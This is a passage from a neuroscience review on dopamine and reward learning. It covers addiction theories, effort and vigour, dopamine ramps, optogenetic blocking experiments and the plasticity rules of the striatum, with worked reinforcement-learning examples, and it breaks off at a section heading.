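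Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues measured the bias with a go/no-go task. For each of four pictures, volunteers must either press a button or hold still, either to win money or to avoid losing it. People readily learn to press for a win and to hold still to avoid a loss, but they have more trouble learning to hold still for a win or to press to avoid a loss.

A simple model adds the value of the picture to the value of pressing. Suppose that holding still wins 80 per cent of the time and pressing 20 per cent, so the learned values are 0.8 and 0.2. If the picture is worth 0.7, the total for pressing is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, which exceeds the 0.8 for holding still, the correct choice. With losses, all the signs reverse, and the picture lowers the value of pressing below that of holding still, even though pressing is now the correct choice.

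Guitart-Masip's group reported in 2014 that levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, made people's learning depend less on whether they were playing for wins or losses. If dopamine only strengthened the pull of reward cues, levodopa should have made this bias worse. Dopamine may therefore also help people control the bias, perhaps through the frontal cortex.

### Two theories of addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge have applied their theory to addiction since 1993. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use sensitise the dopamine system, so that drugs and their cues cause larger responses. Wanting grows but liking does not, and the change can last for years. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even if they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much.

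David Redish proposed in 2004 that addiction is a failure of learning. In his model, a drug that raises dopamine directly adds a surge, D, to the error, and no prediction can cancel it:

error = the larger of (ordinary TD error + D) and D

If D is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, each dose raises the value of drug-taking by at least 0.25, so the value grows without limit. After 100 doses it is at least 25, while the value of a natural reward of 1 never rises above 1.

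Some evidence fits Redish's model. *Disordered gambling* cites recordings from animals taking cocaine in which dopamine responded to both the cue and the drug, as expected if the error never cancels. But the review describes tests in humans as equivocal, and people also become addicted to gambling, which involves no drug.

Two other predictions fail more clearly. If a drug always produces a positive error, blocking should not occur, and punishment straight after the drug should never matter, because the error cannot fall below D. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that blocking does occur with drugs, and that animals ignore punishment only after prolonged use.

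Sensitisation theory explains gambling better. Rats are more attracted to a lever that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food, so uncertainty may strengthen wanting by itself. Drugs for Parkinson's disease that stimulate dopamine receptors also give some patients strong new urges to gamble, shop or binge-eat. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. The drinkers' reports fit the theory but do not show that dopamine caused the change.

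The main evidence against sensitisation comes from brain scans. Many studies find fewer D2 receptors in addicted people, and some find that drugs release less dopamine in them, not more. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use may cause the loss of receptors, and that sensitisation is hard to detect in a scanner because people don't associate scanners with drugs. They cite a study in which cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment showed a sensitised response. The reply is reasonable, but it makes a negative scan weak evidence against the theory. The best test would scan the same users with and without their usual cues.

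Keramati and Gutkin (2012) later revised Redish's model in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, dividing decisions into levels that run from abstract plans down to habits. In their model, drugs gradually inflate the value of drug-taking at the habit level, even if the person still rates it low on reflection. This explains why people keep using drugs they say they want to quit, and why punishment works at first, while plans still control behaviour. Robinson and Berridge doubt that habit is the main problem, because addicted people often have to find money, a dealer and a new way round each obstacle, which they couldn't do by following a fixed routine.

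## Value or error: dopamine ramps, effort and vigour

To decide whether to act and how hard to work, an animal needs a signal of value, meaning how good its prospects are now. In the RPE account, dopamine instead signals how those prospects have just changed. Berke notes in *What does dopamine mean?* that value and error rise together when a cue for reward comes without warning, which makes them hard to tell apart. They can be distinguished when prospects are good and steady, because value is then high and the error is zero.

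### The cost of wasted time

An animal that presses a lever for food must choose how quickly to press. Pressing fast takes more effort, but pressing slowly delays every later reward. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) modelled this trade-off with reinforcement learning and proposed that tonic dopamine signals the average reward rate, R, which is the reward an animal earns per second, net of the effort its actions take. An animal that spends τ (tau) seconds on one action gives up about Rτ in other rewards, which economists call an opportunity cost.

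If the effort of acting quickly costs C/τ, then

total cost = C/τ + Rτ

The first term falls as the animal slows down, and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two effects balance, at C/τ² = R, so

best τ = √(C/R)

With C at 4, the totals are:

| Time taken | Total cost if R is 1 | Total cost if R is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 second | 5 | 8 |
| 2 seconds | 4 | 10 |
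| 4 seconds | 5 | 17 |

Quadrupling the reward rate R halves the best time, from two seconds to one. The same R applies to every action. A hungry rat, for which food is worth more, should therefore groom faster, because grooming keeps it away from the lever. This could explain why hungry animals do almost everything more quickly. It also explains how a change in dopamine could alter an animal's speed at once, before the animal has learned anything.

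### Effort

In experiments by John Salamone's group, rats with little dopamine left in the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever almost as often as healthy rats when each press earned a pellet, but far less often when a pellet required many presses. The rats still wanted food, so Salamone's group argued that accumbens dopamine helps animals to overcome the effort that a reward requires.

Niv and colleagues reproduced this result by reducing R by 60 per cent in their model. According to the formula, each action should then take about 58 per cent longer, however many presses a pellet requires. The slowing is hard to see on an easy schedule because the rat spends most of its time eating. Suppose eating a pellet takes 5 seconds and each press slows from 1 second to 1.6. With one press per pellet, the rat makes 9 per cent fewer presses in a session. With 16 presses per pellet, it makes 31 per cent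 fewer. The model therefore predicts that timing each press will reveal slowing even on the easy schedule.

Salamone's group also gave rats a choice between one pellet and four pellets behind a barrier. Healthy rats usually climbed the barrier, but rats with depleted dopamine came to prefer the single pellet. A lower R explains slower climbing but not the change in choice, which Niv and colleagues attribute to learning from weaker phasic signals. If the learned value of each option halves, the advantage of climbing shrinks from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may not be worth the effort. On this account, a rat should still choose the barrier on the first trial after losing dopamine, but climb it more slowly. If dopamine instead directly reduces how much effort counts against an option, the choice should change immediately.

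Evidence that tonic dopamine tracks the reward rate is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Ulrik Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when rewards were more frequent. Levodopa strengthened this relationship, as the theory predicts. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested healthy people on two effort tasks and found that opportunity cost did not explain dopamine's effect on their vigour.

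In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, mice earned more if they waited before licking. When they were earning more, they licked later and their baseline dopamine signals were lower. In tasks where starting quickly earns more, by contrast, higher dopamine goes with a higher reward rate. Baseline dopamine may therefore be more closely related to how soon an animal acts than to how much it earns.

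### Quick changes and the force of a movement

Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) tested whether brief changes in dopamine make a movement more or less vigorous, in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*. Mice pressed a lever against resistance with the left forepaw. Destroying the dopamine neurons on the right side of the brain, which controls that paw, made the presses slower and smaller. Damage on the left side had much less effect, so a general loss of motivation cannot explain the result.

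Levodopa restored the vigour of the presses. After the same kind of damage, it also raised the steady signal from a dopamine sensor but did not bring back the rapid fluctuations, so a steady level of dopamine was apparently enough to restore vigour.

The researchers then inhibited dopamine neurons for two seconds, or stimulated them for one second, at the start of about 30 per cent of trials in healthy mice. Neither treatment changed the speed or size of the presses. The stimulation was strong enough to make the same mice repeat an action that triggered it, and the mice pressed harder when the researchers raised the distance needed for a reward. The stimulation is therefore unlikely to have been too weak, or the measure too crude, to show an effect.

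These results fit the idea that dopamine influences vigour slowly, but they do not show that its steady level represents the reward rate. Movement might only require dopamine to stay above some minimum. The experiment also concerned the force of a press, so brief changes in dopamine could still affect how soon an animal starts, or train it to press harder in future.

*Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* reports that people sped up in the middle of a reach when the reward was better than expected and slowed down when it was worse, which is too fast a change for a slow signal to produce. The study inferred dopamine's role from these movements without measuring dopamine, so another signal might be responsible.

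### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

In 2013 Mark Howe and colleagues measured dopamine in the striatum of rats running through mazes for food, and found the pattern expected of a value signal. Dopamine ramped up gradually until the rat reached the goal, rather than bursting at the start. The ramp reached a similar peak in short and long mazes, and a higher peak for larger rewards. When a rat paused on the way, the dopamine level closely matched its distance from the goal.

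A stable ramp seems impossible for a TD error, because learning should remove any error an animal can predict. Suppose that one location has a stored value of 0.5 and the next 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.9. Moving from the first to the second produces an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first value rises to 0.61 and the next error is only 0.11. After five trials, the error is below 0.01. A rat that has run the same maze many times should therefore have almost no error along the way.

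Arif Hamid, Joshua Berke and colleagues strengthened the case that dopamine signals value in 2016. Their rats chose between two ports whose chances of reward changed without warning. Dopamine in the accumbens followed the reward rate over minutes and the value of the rat's current state within each trial.

Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, then compared dopamine release with the firing of dopamine neurons in the same task. They used light to identify 27 VTA dopamine neurons, which fired bursts at cues. The burst at the cue for a reward was larger when recent rewards had been scarce, as RPE predicts. But the neurons' background firing was the same in good and bad periods, and it did not rise as the rats approached a port. Dopamine release in the accumbens core did differ between good and bad periods, and it rose as the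 rats approached. In every recording session with the fast sensor, release matched value better than it matched RPE or the reward rate.

Mohebi and colleagues concluded that bursts of dopamine cell firing drive learning, while local control of dopamine release in the accumbens drives motivation. *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation* (Mohebi, Collins and Berke, 2023) identifies acetylcholine as one of the chemicals that can increase dopamine release there.

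Their results also challenge the idea of a separate tonic signal. Dopamine seemed to follow the reward rate when the researchers measured it once a minute, but the faster sensor showed rapid rises and falls within each trial, which the slower measurements had averaged together.

The mismatch between firing and release would be a serious problem for the RPE account if the recorded neurons were the ones that supplied the dopamine. The researchers recorded from the right area, but their tracer labelled only 21 per cent of the dopamine neurons there as projecting to the accumbens core, a figure they consider an underestimate. They also recorded two neurons that did project to the core, and these behaved like the rest. Other neurons might still ramp. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* reports ramps in the activity of VTA dopamine neurons in a different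 task, in which animals navigated to a goal.

### A value curve that steepens near the goal

Samuel Gershman proposed in *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors* (2014) that a TD error can ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. Correctly learned values also rise on the way to a reward, but produce no errors because discounting exactly cancels the rise.

Suppose instead that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the animal's sense of distance distorts the values of the last four locations to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The errors between one location and the next are then

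0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16

0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32

Both value and error now ramp, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a recording of an ordinary run. In *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020) separated them by changing how mice moved through a virtual corridor. On some trials, the scene jumped forward, stopped, or moved at a different speed.

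| Change to the scene | If dopamine signals value | If dopamine signals a TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps towards the goal | Steps up to a higher level and stays there | Brief burst at the jump |
| Stops | Holds its level | Falls |
| Moves faster | Reaches the same peak sooner | Rises higher |

In the example, a jump from the first location to the last gives an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, but only at the moment of the jump. Stopping at the third location gives an error of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04. At double speed, the animal goes straight from the first location to the third, and the error is 0.26 instead of the 0.08 at normal speed.

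In all three cases, dopamine behaved like an error. This is strong evidence against a pure value signal, because the two theories made opposite predictions about the same trials. Kim and colleagues also found ramps in the firing of dopamine neurons, in their axons and in dopamine release, so local control of release was not needed to explain the ramps in this task. Their results do not explain why dopamine stayed high when Howe's rats paused. Those rats chose when to stop and the mice did not, but nobody has shown that this difference matters, and the examples of pausing came from single trials.

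### Why learning does not remove the ramp

A steep value curve explains the shape of a ramp but not how it survives learning. One answer is that animals forget. Ayaka Kato and Kenji Morita proposed in 2016 that stored values decay, so the animal must keep relearning them. Once learning and forgetting balance, the gain on each trial equals the loss:

learning rate × error = share forgotten × value

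If an animal forgets 5 per cent of each value between trials and has a learning rate of 0.5, the error at every location is a tenth of the value there, so during an ordinary run the error has the same shape as value. Mohebi and colleagues object that an error still cannot explain how dopamine affects motivation from moment to moment.

Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, offer a different explanation for the shorter rises that occur just before a rat presses a lever. The part of the brain that predicts value may lack precise information about when the part that chooses actions will act. If waiting is worth 0.6 and being about to press is worth 0.9, each decision to press produces a positive error of about 0.3, even in a trained animal. For the long ramps in mazes, they suggest a signal related to opportunity cost. When an animal discounts future rewards, each second of delay loses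 a fixed share of the reward's present value, so the loss per second grows as the animal gets closer.

Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, explain ramps as the result of a fast, model-based learner training a slow, model-free one. The error compares the stored value of the present location with a target that is partly model-based:

error = reward + discounted mix of model-based and stored value of the next location − stored value of the present one

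Suppose that the stored values are still zero and are weighted equally with the model's values, and that discounting is negligible. If the model gives the next location a value of 0.3 far from the goal and 0.9 near it, the errors are 0.15 and 0.45, so the error ramps up towards the goal. The ramp is useful because the slow learner learns faster from these errors than it could from its own estimates.

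The theory can also explain how dopamine varies as rats forage in a maze where the best place to find food keeps changing. Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023) found, in *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, that dopamine ramps followed the value of each location. After a reward, value spread gradually back along the path the rat had taken, but it also changed in other parts of the maze, as if the rat had inferred those changes from a mental map.

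In Priestley and Akam's theory, a ramp should fade once the stored values catch up with the model. Akash Guru and colleagues found in 2020 that ramps shrank with long training, but in *Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release*, ramps in rats were stable over 14 days. Reviewers for eLife argued that an ordinary TD error already explains the jumps in virtual reality, so those results do not favour the new theory. They also argued that the circuit described by Campbell and colleagues seems to take the present and next values from the same source, whereas the theory needs the model to affect mainly the next value.

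### The time between trials

Ramps also depend on the time between trials, which few of these theories predicted. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar water one second after it ended. The tone's pitch either stayed the same or changed steadily to signal that the reward was getting closer. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

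Dopamine ramped only when the tone changed and the gap was short. The ramps appeared on the first day that both conditions held and disappeared on the first day that either did not. Even within a session, a longer gap before a trial led to a weaker ramp on that trial. Mice running down a virtual corridor also had ramps only when the gap was short, although the change took longer to appear.

The researchers predicted this from ANCCR, in which memory traces fade faster when rewards are frequent. In their simulation, when the gap is short, the end of the tone leaves a trace about ten times as strong as the one left by its start, but when the gap is long, the trace is less than twice as strong. The later parts of the tone therefore get much more credit than the earlier parts only when the gap is short.

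Value and RPE theories can also fit the result, but they need opposite assumptions. A value theory must assume that a short gap makes the animal discount future rewards more steeply, whereas one RPE model must assume that it makes discounting less steep. Neither assumption follows from its theory, so the result favours ANCCR, though Floeder and colleagues did not design the experiment to choose between theories.

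It also weakens the idea that ramps directly increase motivation. Whether or not dopamine ramped, the mice licked at similar rates during the last few seconds of the tone and ran equally fast just before the reward in the corridor. But both tasks were easy, and a ramp might matter more when an animal has to decide whether a long effort is worthwhile.

### What remains of the value account

The shape of ramps alone no longer gives the value account much support, because several kinds of error produce the same shape. The best evidence for the account is the dopamine release that Mohebi and colleagues saw without matching changes in firing. Repeating the jumps and pauses of Kim's experiment in their task, while recording both firing and release, would show whether that release follows value or the rate at which value changes.

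Whether dopamine signals value or error may depend on the part of the accumbens. *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis* (de Jong, Liang and Lammel, 2025) reports that dopamine in the medial accumbens followed the discounted value of future reward, while dopamine in the lateral accumbens followed how quickly that value was changing. If so, dopamine could serve different purposes in different parts of the striatum. If both signals reach the same neurons, something other than the rise in dopamine must determine whether it leads to learning or action.

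## What animals learn when dopamine is switched on or off

Recordings show that dopamine follows prediction errors. Optogenetic experiments test whether animals learn from it, and what they learn.

A pulse of dopamine activity clearly affects behaviour. Mice will press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that some keep pressing even when they also get a foot shock. There are at least four possible reasons:

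- The pulse is rewarding, so food with a pulse is like a bigger portion of food.
- The pulse acts as a prediction error, which raises the value of the cues before it even if the animal fully expected the food.
- The pulse raises the learning rate, so the animal learns more from whatever error already exists.
- The pulse links events, so the animal learns that one leads to another without coming to value either.

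Lever pressing does not separate these explanations, but blocking can. Suppose that cue A already predicts food when the experimenter adds cue X.

| What the pulse does | Pulse with the food only after X joins A | Pulse with the food from the start | Pulse as one neutral cue follows another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a reward | Animal learns about X | Blocking | First cue gains value |
| Acts as a prediction error | Animal learns about X | Animal learns about X | First cue gains value |
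| Raises the learning rate | Blocking | Blocking | Faster learning of the usual kind |
| Links events | Animal learns about X | Animal learns about X | Animal links the cues, but neither gains value |

### Restoring blocked learning

In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) taught rats to enter a port for sugar water during a sound. After 14 or 15 sessions, they added a flashing light to the sound. For the next four days, they stimulated dopamine neurons in the VTA for one second each time the rats got sugar water. They then presented the light alone, without sugar water or stimulation.

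One control group lacked the light-sensitive channel, to control for effects of the surgery and the laser itself. Another had the channel but received the stimulation between trials, to control for any general effect of extra dopamine activity. On the first test trial, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water spent more time in the port than either control group. The difference averaged over all three test trials was just short of statistical significance.

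Steinberg and colleagues also tested negative errors. They replaced the sugar water with plain water and, in a later experiment, with nothing. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar water was due kept responding to the sound more than the controls did. They also reached the port faster the next day, without stimulation. Their responding still fell somewhat, perhaps because the stimulation did not fully cancel the dip in dopamine activity that normally occurs when an expected reward doesn't come.

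Neither result rules out that the pulse made the sugar water seem better. To test this, the researchers paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. Stimulation can, however, increase the value of a cue. Schultz describes monkeys that, after 20 to 25 repetitions, came to prefer a picture followed by juice and stimulation to one followed by juice alone.

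### Surprise or added worth

Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, compared the first two explanations directly by stimulating dopamine neurons each time food was delivered, from the start of training. If each pulse of stimulation acts as a reward worth 0.5 and the food is worth 1, cue A comes to predict 1.5. The rat still gets 1.5 when cue X is added, so there is no error and X stays blocked. If the pulse sets the error to 0.5 on every trial, X gains value however much reward the rat expects.

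The experiment used 36 rats in four groups. Each rat also learned about a control cue, Z, which appeared with a cue that had predicted nothing, so blocking should not affect it. The group with stimulation at the food in both phases responded to X as much as to Z. The other three groups showed blocking:

- One group received the same light but had no light-sensitive channel.
- Another received stimulation between trials, to test whether its timing mattered.
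- The third received stimulation with the food that followed Z, to test whether the pulse made food more valuable. These rats responded to Z no more than the other groups did.

The third control is weaker than it looks, because an artificial error should also have strengthened Z. But the main result is hard to explain if the pulse is an ordinary reward. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025), a commentary on research that separates the two explanations, also concludes that dopamine drives learning by generating an RPE and not simply by changing how valuable the reward seems.

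The result also depends on the pulse overriding the neurons' natural activity. If the pulse only added 0.5 to the natural error, cue A would again reach a value of 1.5. The food alone would then cause an error of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which would cancel the pulse. Dopamine neurons may be unable to cancel a strong artificial pulse because they can lower their firing only slightly.

Mice treat a pulse of dopamine stimulation much like a reward when it is the only outcome. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), mice turned a wheel left or right to receive one second of stimulation. One direction produced it on 70 per cent of trials and the other on 10 per cent, and the mice adjusted when the probabilities swapped. Campbell and colleagues found that dopamine activity developed TD errors when they conditioned mice with stimulation in the lateral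 accumbens. The stimulation could also produce these results by acting as an artificial prediction error, which would raise the value of whatever came before it.

The learning-rate explanation fits the results of these blocking experiments worst, unless the rats predicted the food imperfectly, which would have left some error for the pulse to multiply.

### Silencing dopamine neurons

If a burst can act as a positive error, a pause should act as a negative one. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this by Chun Yun Chang and colleagues in 2016. In simplified form, rats learned that each of two cues predicted one food pellet. Rescorla had found that when two such cues appear together with only one pellet, both normally lose strength. Chang's group presented the cues together with both pellets, so there was no natural error, but briefly silenced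 dopamine neurons when the food arrived. The rats later responded less to each cue, as if a pellet had been missing.

In 2018 the same group reported that brief pauses in dopamine firing could turn a cue into a conditioned inhibitor, which reduces an animal's expectation of reward. Prolonged pauses did not have this effect. The length of the inhibition therefore matters in any such experiment, including the one in which Namboodiri's group silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds during retrospective extinction.

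Maes et al. (2020) inhibited dopamine neurons to find out what the dopamine burst at a cue does. In TD learning, the burst is a prediction error, so it should cause the animal to learn about anything that predicts the cue. But the burst might instead carry the prediction of reward itself. They tested both ideas in the same 16 rats, after teaching them that light A led to food.

In the second-order conditioning test, two new sounds, C and D, each came before A, without food. The researchers silenced dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of A on trials with C. For D, they silenced the neurons between trials, to control for any general effect of the inhibition. The rats later responded less to C than to D, so the dopamine burst at A was necessary for learning. Both explanations predict this result, because A could not produce an error without a prediction of reward.

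The blocking test can show whether the dopamine burst at cue A carries the prediction of food. If it does, silencing the burst should leave the food unexpected, so the rats should learn about a sound added to A. But they responded equally little to the added sound whether the inhibition came at A or between trials. They responded more to a control sound that blocking should not affect, so they could learn about a new sound.

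The experiment is good evidence that the dopamine burst at a cue works as a prediction error. The effect on second-order conditioning was modest and would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test, but a separate group of rats showed it too. The experiment does not show whether the error concerns only value.

### Links between neutral cues

In 2017 researchers in the same network of laboratories tried to restore blocked learning without any reward. They first taught rats that a light, A, was followed by a sound, X. They then played one of two new sounds, C or D, with the light. Because A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about either new sound. When the new sound was C, the rats received stimulation as X began, and when it was D, they received it later, between trials. The rats then learned that X predicted food.

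In the final test, the rats checked the food port more during C than during D. They checked it less after the food had become associated with illness, so C seemed to remind them of the food itself. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons as one neutral cue ended and the next began prevented rats from linking the two. Dopamine therefore seems able to create such links, and rats seem to need it to learn them normally.

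But C might also have gained value from the pulse. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues tested this by letting rats press levers to hear the cues (*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, 2020). Rats given the same training pressed equally little for C and D. They pressed more for X, which had directly preceded food, so the test could detect value.

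A second experiment tested a case in which the two explanations predict opposite results. After 12 pairings of two neutral cues, A then B, rats usually respond to A once B comes to predict food. After 48 pairings, they respond less, perhaps because they have learned to treat "B after A" as different from B alone. If the dopamine pulse adds value, stimulation during 12 pairings should increase responding. If it strengthens the link between the cues, it should act like extra pairings and reduce responding. Stimulation reduced responding, which supports the second explanation.

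In the third experiment, one sound led to food only after a light, and another only without the light. Stimulation at the sounds that followed the light helped rats learn both rules. After 280 trials with stimulation, the stimulated rats pressed no more for the light than the control rats did. A higher learning rate could also explain the faster learning here, since the rats still had errors to learn from.

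Defenders of the value account can argue that the experiments, with six to 14 stimulated rats in each, may have been too small to detect a modest gain in value. They can also cite Saunders, Richard and colleagues, who found in 2018 that a cue paired only with dopamine stimulation can become a conditioned stimulus, which triggers behaviour and dopamine activity of its own. Sharpe and colleagues accept that such cues can gain value, and their own rats pressed a lever for stimulation. They argue that a pulse of dopamine adds value when it is long or has no clear external cause, but links two events when it occurs as one follows the other. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by varying these conditions within one experiment.

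Gershman's learner, which tracks how the values of different cues rise and fall together, might explain why rats checked the food port during C. But the learner would also give C value, which is harder to reconcile with the rats' lack of interest in pressing for C. Dopamine may instead signal errors in predicting many features of the world, including value. Seitz et al. (2022) added to the case for a broader signal by finding that inhibiting dopamine neurons disrupted learning about cues that came after a reward instead of before it. A learner that only predicts future reward would be unlikely to link such a cue to the reward that preceded it.

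### Learning without dopamine

Some learning does not need dopamine. If mice cannot make dopamine, they hardly move or eat, and they starve unless they receive levodopa, which restores it. In 2005 Richard Palmiter's group at the University of Washington gave such mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring dopamine, and trained them to find food in a T-shaped maze. When the mice later received levodopa, they behaved as if they had learned where the food was. The group concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to learn about them.

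The result rules out the strong claim that all reward learning depends on dopamine. It is weaker evidence about normal mice, which may use dopamine for learning that other systems can take over. Caffeine also acts on D2 neurons, so it may replace some effects of dopamine, though not a burst timed to a reward. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* tested normal mice on a version of the two-step task, with one second of inhibition on a quarter of trials. It found that rewards could guide choices without dopamine, as expected if the mice treated rewards as evidence about which option was currently good.

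Palmiter's experiment also shows how poor performance can be mistaken for poor learning. An animal with little dopamine may know where the food is but not go there. Researchers usually address this by training animals with dopamine blocked and testing them with it restored, as Flagel's group did with sign-trackers. But what an animal learns on a drug may not fully transfer to a test without it. Drugs also act for far longer than a burst of dopamine lasts, so, as Steinberg and colleagues point out, drug experiments cannot show which dopamine signal mattered.

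Dopamine's effects on learning are hard to separate from its effects on performance. Optogenetic experiments reduce this problem by testing animals later, without stimulation. Sharpe and colleagues also turned the laser off on half of the trials in one session, and the rats responded just as much. But the problem remains. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured subtle movements with force sensors and argue that dopamine adjusts behaviour as it happens. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue that dopamine both contributes to learning and directly affects behaviour.

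Even blocking may partly reflect performance rather than learning. On one view, rats learn about the added cue but respond to it weakly because the other cue is a better predictor. Repeatedly presenting the better predictor without reward sometimes restores the response to the added cue, though the evidence is mixed. If this view is right, dopamine stimulation might strengthen an existing link between the added cue and reward instead of creating one.

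### How artificial the pulses are

Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons at 20 pulses a second. At that rate, a burst of natural length would contain two to four spikes, but they delivered 20 pulses with each serving of sugar water, and 60 each time in the experiments on missing rewards. They had checked the stimulation's effects in anaesthetised animals and in tissue outside the body, but not in awake rats. Matching axon stimulation to natural dopamine release makes it more natural, but the axons still release dopamine in unison.

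Stimulating dopamine neurons all together matters most in the experiments on neutral cues. If different neurons carry errors about different things, this stimulation produces every kind of error at once. Rats might then link two sounds because of a few neurons that would normally respond to such events, or because of a signal that never occurs naturally. The inhibition experiments are more convincing because they remove activity that was already there, although they silence the neurons for 2.5 seconds, which is also much longer than a natural dip.

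The location of the stimulation can change the result. Saunders and colleagues found that cues paired with stimulation in the VTA became attractive, while those paired with stimulation in the SNc made rats move more vigorously. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine stimulation made mice avoid a port in one laboratory and repeat a choice in another. Most of the experiments on blocking and neutral cues stimulated the VTA, so their results may not apply to other dopamine neurons.

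## How the striatum computes and uses the error

A pulse of dopamine can change what an animal does the next day, so it must leave a lasting change in the brain. That change most likely occurs at the connections from the cortex to striatal neurons. Many of these connections end on spines, tiny bulges on the branches of the receiving neuron. A spine grows as its connection strengthens. Dopamine reaches huge numbers of spines at once, so something else must determine which of them change.

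### A rule with three factors

Most models use a three-factor rule, in which a connection changes only if the sending neuron was active, the receiving neuron was active, and dopamine then moved away from its usual level:

change in strength = learning rate × x × y × δ

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and δ is dopamine relative to its baseline. If any of them is zero, the connection does not change.

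Reward usually comes after the activity that earned it, so each connection also needs an eligibility trace. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write this as two equations. In simplified form:

rate of change of e = ηxy − e/τ

rate of change of w = e × δ

The trace, e, builds up when both neurons are active and fades afterwards. The connection's strength, w, changes only if dopamine changes while some of the trace remains. The learning rate is η (eta), and τ sets how slowly the trace fades. If τ is one second, 37 per cent of the trace is left after one second and 2 per cent after four.

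Theorists had predicted a trace of about this length before anyone measured it. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps a bottle on the third attempt. A trace much shorter than a second would be gone before the milk arrived, while with a much longer one, the milk would reinforce the failed attempts almost as strongly as the successful one.

Yagishita and colleagues measured the trace in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014). In slices of the mouse nucleus accumbens, they used light to release glutamate, the transmitter that cortical neurons use, at a single spine. They made the receiving neuron fire immediately afterwards, and repeated this pairing ten times in one second. They stimulated dopamine fibres for about a third of a second, at various delays. After 15 rounds, the spine grew only if dopamine came between 0.3 and 2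 seconds after the glutamate. Dopamine one second before the pairing began, or five seconds after, had no effect.

The time window for dopamine to act depends on cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that switches on an enzyme called protein kinase A. Dopamine raises cyclic AMP, but in the neuron's thin branches another enzyme breaks it down so fast that protein kinase A becomes active only when dopamine arrives at the right time.

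A two-second window is too short for many learning tasks. In the experiment by Amo and colleagues, water came three seconds after the odour began. TD learning offers a way round this, because the error moves back towards the cue and eventually falls within the window. Neurons that keep firing during the delay would also help.

Experiments in whole animals are less precise about timing but support the same conclusion. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes an experiment in which electrically stimulating the substantia nigra strengthened connections from the cortex to the striatum if dopamine receptors were working. In another experiment, pairing an odour with dopamine release strengthened the ventral striatum's response to that odour.

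### Opposite lessons for D1 and D2 neurons

D1 and D2 receptors have opposite effects on cyclic AMP. Dopamine raises it in D1 neurons and lowers it in D2 neurons, so the same change in dopamine teaches them opposite lessons:

| Recently active connection | Dopamine rises | Dopamine falls |
|---|---|---|
| Onto a D1 neuron | Strengthens | Weakens |
| Onto a D2 neuron | Weakens | Strengthens |

D2 receptors also bind dopamine tightly, so many of them are occupied even at the resting level. A burst may therefore fill few more, whereas a dip empties some of them. In brain slices, a dip as short as 0.4 seconds let spines on D2 neurons grow. This sensitivity could help the striatum learn from the dips that occur when an expected reward is omitted, even though these dips remove only a few spikes.

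These opposite rules make sense because the two types of neuron have opposite effects on movement. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the thalamus and the movement centres of the brainstem. As *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* explains, D1 neurons inhibit the output nuclei, which allows movement. D2 neurons act through a longer route that keeps movement inhibited. A burst of dopamine should therefore make the last action more likely, and a dip should make it less likely.

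### The critic and the actor

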